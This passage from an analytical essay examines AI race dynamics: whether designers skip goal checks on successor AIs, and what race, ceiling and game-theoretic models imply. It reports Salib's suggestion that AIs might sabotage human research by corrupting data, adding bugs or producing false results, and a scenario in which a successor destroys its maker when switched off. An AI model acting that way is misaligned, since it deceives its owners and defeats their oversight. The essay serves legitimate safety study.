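A careful designer that gives up the check to keep pace with its rivals will almost certainly lose its original goal, even if it wins the race. If 20% of unchecked successors have the wrong goal, the chance that all 25 generations keep the original one is about 0.4%. With the check described above, about 5% of the successors that pass have the wrong goal, and the chance that 20 generations in a row keep the original one is still only about 34%.

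The size of the lead is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table counts only completed generations.

| Change to the example | Unchecked rival's lead at week 20 | Lead at week 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| The check takes half a week | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| The check takes a week longer each generation | 4-fold | 32,768-fold |
| 24% of candidates fail, and the designer starts each of those generations again | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |
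| Nobody can exceed 1,024 times the starting capability | 2-fold | None |
| The careful designer starts 32-fold ahead | None; it is still 16-fold ahead | None; the two are level |

The third row matters most for how long verification takes. If each system checks the next and gets better at checking as fast as successors get more capable, the gap at each step stays the same and the check can still take a week. If people have to do part of the work, the gap between them and the successor widens with each generation. In the oversight games, success fell as that gap widened, so to keep its risk constant a designer would have to spend longer on each check or find a better method. If the delay grows by one week per generation, the rival's lead increases from 32-fold to more than 30,000-fold.

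The race may also overstate how much a designer loses from a delay, because the designer in it does nothing else during a check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose computing power doubles every six months regardless of its choices. At full speed, the company spends half of its computing power on capability research and takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it spends a quarter instead, it takes 22.1 months, only 23% longer, because it has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. A designer that gives up some computing power to run checks alongside its research, instead of stopping, might therefore lose less than the simple race implies.

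If capability has a ceiling, the rival that skips checks reaches it at week 40 and the careful designer at week 50, and the rival's lead never exceeds four-fold. If the check takes a week longer each generation, the careful designer reaches the ceiling at week 95, and the rival has a 32-fold lead at week 40. Carlsmith notes that many writers about the far future assume technology will reach such a limit, but he is unsure that it will. A ceiling also protects the careful designer only if the rival doesn't use its early lead to claim everything first.

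Each doubling of the careful designer's initial lead gives it another 20 weeks before its rival catches up, so a 32-fold lead lasts 100 weeks. If the check takes a week longer each generation, the same lead lasts only 40 weeks. A large lead could also make the leader safer but its pursuers more dangerous, because a designer that is behind may become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who were trailing chose the faster, unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done.

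Strong defence helps in a similar way. In the basic race, a careful designer that can defend what it has against a rival ten times as capable is safe for 66 weeks, and one that can hold out against a rival a thousand times as capable is safe for about 200. With the ceiling and a fixed one-week check, the rival's lead stays below ten-fold, so either designer is safe permanently. Carlsmith is sceptical of how confidently people tell him that defence will have the advantage in space. A reader of his talk put the chance of that at about 80%. But defence protects only what a designer already holds, and a faster rival can still take whatever nobody has claimed.

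### Rivals that share the danger

Successors built without checking may turn on their makers, so a line of AIs that skips checking may not remain a single competitor, as the race assumes it does. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that builds a stronger system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware the paperclip AI runs on, and when the paperclip AI tries to switch it off, the new system destroys it.

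The risk that a model takes control should deter most designers that skip checks, because most are not indifferent to the outcome. A company that wants profits would lose them if its model took control. It may skip the check because it underestimates the danger or thinks a rival will go ahead anyway, but it still has a reason to stop. A truly indifferent designer would accept its own destruction as long as something powerful replaced it. The argument about selection applies to any designer that behaves as if it were indifferent, but an appeal to self-interest can work on those that are merely careless.

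*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when self-interest is enough to slow two firms down. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero to a maximum speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

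They compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, a leader stops at some chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up, while a firm that is behind races to draw level. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both patterns are when it is moderate, and only pacing is when it is high.

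If the threshold stands for the most capable system that existing checks can cover, the model describes the effect of better verification. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance, at some levels of danger it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

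Gan models three companies and reaches a less hopeful result. They get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months if one rule set the same pace for all of them, because each company gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The model's starting assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates, so the comparisons between policies are more useful than the absolute figures.

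If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The common pace would reduce it to 4.1%. In the model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds, so extra months help a great deal, and a bigger safety budget in a short race can't make up for losing them. A company that slows down alone gets only part of this benefit, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

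That is a problem for voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow frontier development, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Audits could still lower the risk, but in the model they don't reduce what each company gains from going faster.

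A careful company might hope to win the market with safer products and funders who don't insist on profit. *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (Gans, 2023) models such a company under favourable assumptions and finds that this strategy fails. In the model, once for-profit firms have released unrestricted products, the careful company has neither the incentive nor the ability to minimise the use of those products, and it can't pre-empt them either.

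### Would AI designers decline to race?

AIs might behave better than companies. In Gans's economic model, which Salib set out to improve on, there are no property rights, and any agent can seize everything that a weaker one holds. A paperclip AI starts with no strength and has to build specialised helpers to improve. It considers a research helper, which would find ways to make clips from more materials, and a power helper, which would get better and better at seizing resources.

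The paperclip AI refuses to build a power helper because the helper would soon be stronger than the AI and would take all of the AI's materials, leaving it with no paperclips. It can safely build the research helper, which has no strength of its own and, by the same reasoning, would not build a power helper either. The paperclip AI therefore has to trade for its steel, and people are no worse off for having created it.

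Gans considers whether the AI could design a helper that gathers power but wants to hand its resources back. The helper could never be certain that it had gathered enough, and since switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep gathering. He leaves open whether an AI that improves by changing itself could bind its later self to its original goal. If it could, the result would no longer hold, and the AI would have reason to seek power. So if goals were easy to verify, the restraint that the model depends on would disappear, which would be good for the AI's goals but not necessarily for people.

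The restraint also does not affect an indifferent designer. Under Gans's definition, a control problem arises only if the maker and the new system have different interests. An indifferent designer has no such conflict, so it switches the power helper on.

Salib argues that AIs that fear their successors could agree not to build them, for three reasons. They might show each other their code. Exact copies could predict each other's choices. And only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, whereas dozens of human laboratories around the world have to coordinate today.

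He also suggests that the situation may be less difficult than the Prisoner's Dilemma and closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Suppose two AIs each get 3 if both refrain from building a successor and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Refraining is then the better choice for an AI that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to refrain. So in a stag hunt, two goal-preserving designers can cooperate without enforcement if they trust each other enough.

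*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes experiments in which language models played games by submitting programs that could read each other before acting. Some of these programs analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it, as Critch's FairBots do with proofs. But those programs are written for the game, while a trained AI's plans are spread over its weights. Salib concedes in a footnote that reading the relevant part of a rival's code may be a hard interpretability problem. To trust a rival's promise, an AI would then have to learn what a trained network intends, which is the same problem that made it afraid of its successor.

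Current models don't reliably choose restraint either. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models play companies in a race with a hidden finishing time. In each round, a safe move advances a company by 1, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 and has a higher immediate payoff. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but it may then lose everything. The probability of this loss rises with the share of the company's moves that were unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

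The seven models showed no common strategy. Models that acted unsafely about equally often could respond differently to risk, to their opponents' moves and to being ahead or behind. Some could recall the rules well but lost track of the state of the race, and describing the same game in different words could change their moves. The results, which Pham and colleagues present as exploratory, give little reason to count on an agreement among such models, though more capable ones may understand the game better.

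Even AIs that cooperate perfectly with each other would still have to deal with agents outside their group. Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave every participant worse off, which better coordination can prevent, from contests with an agent that wants the outcome the others hope to avoid. His example is a "locust-like" agent that values consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It would gain nothing from a slower race, so the others have nothing to offer it. An indifferent designer is similar if it values speed for its own sake, but one that only wants powerful successors eventually might accept a slower pace in return for a guaranteed share.

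People might also keep building more capable AIs. Salib suggests that existing AIs might respond by sabotaging human research, for example by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. He presents this as a way AIs could protect people from superintelligence. It would also require AIs to deceive their owners to serve their own goals, which is what a check on those AIs should catch.

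### Sharing the check

A cautious designer can share its checking methods with rivals without giving them more capable systems. If a shared tool cuts the check from a week to half a week, the 32-fold lead at week 100 falls to 8-fold. In the decision example, removing the delay completely would make checking worth 0.84, compared with 0.80 for deploying unchecked, even if a bad successor is worthless rather than harmful. A rival that was skipping the check to save time would then have a selfish reason to use it.

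None of the race models directly covers shared checking tools. The closest is Gan's case in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, each company's research adds danger at every company's frontier, and they all slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Shared checks should slow the race less than immediate publication would, because they would not remove the reward for arriving first. They could also become less reliable if successors learned how to pass them from published descriptions.

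A designer that doesn't care whether its successor shares its goals would skip even a free, instant check, because the result would sometimes be a reason to keep the old system, so someone would have to make it check. Christiano notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a reckless minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority instead. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this kind of constraint on competition, but he worries that it could lead to problems such as stagnation and tyranny.

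A rule that everyone must check is narrower than most of the constraints he has in mind. In the race, it would put both lines on five-week generations, so neither would gain a lead by skipping the check, and each would complete 20 generations by week 100 instead of 25. An inspector enforcing the rule would only have to confirm that a rival had run the check and respected the result, which should be easier than finding out the goals of the rival's successor.
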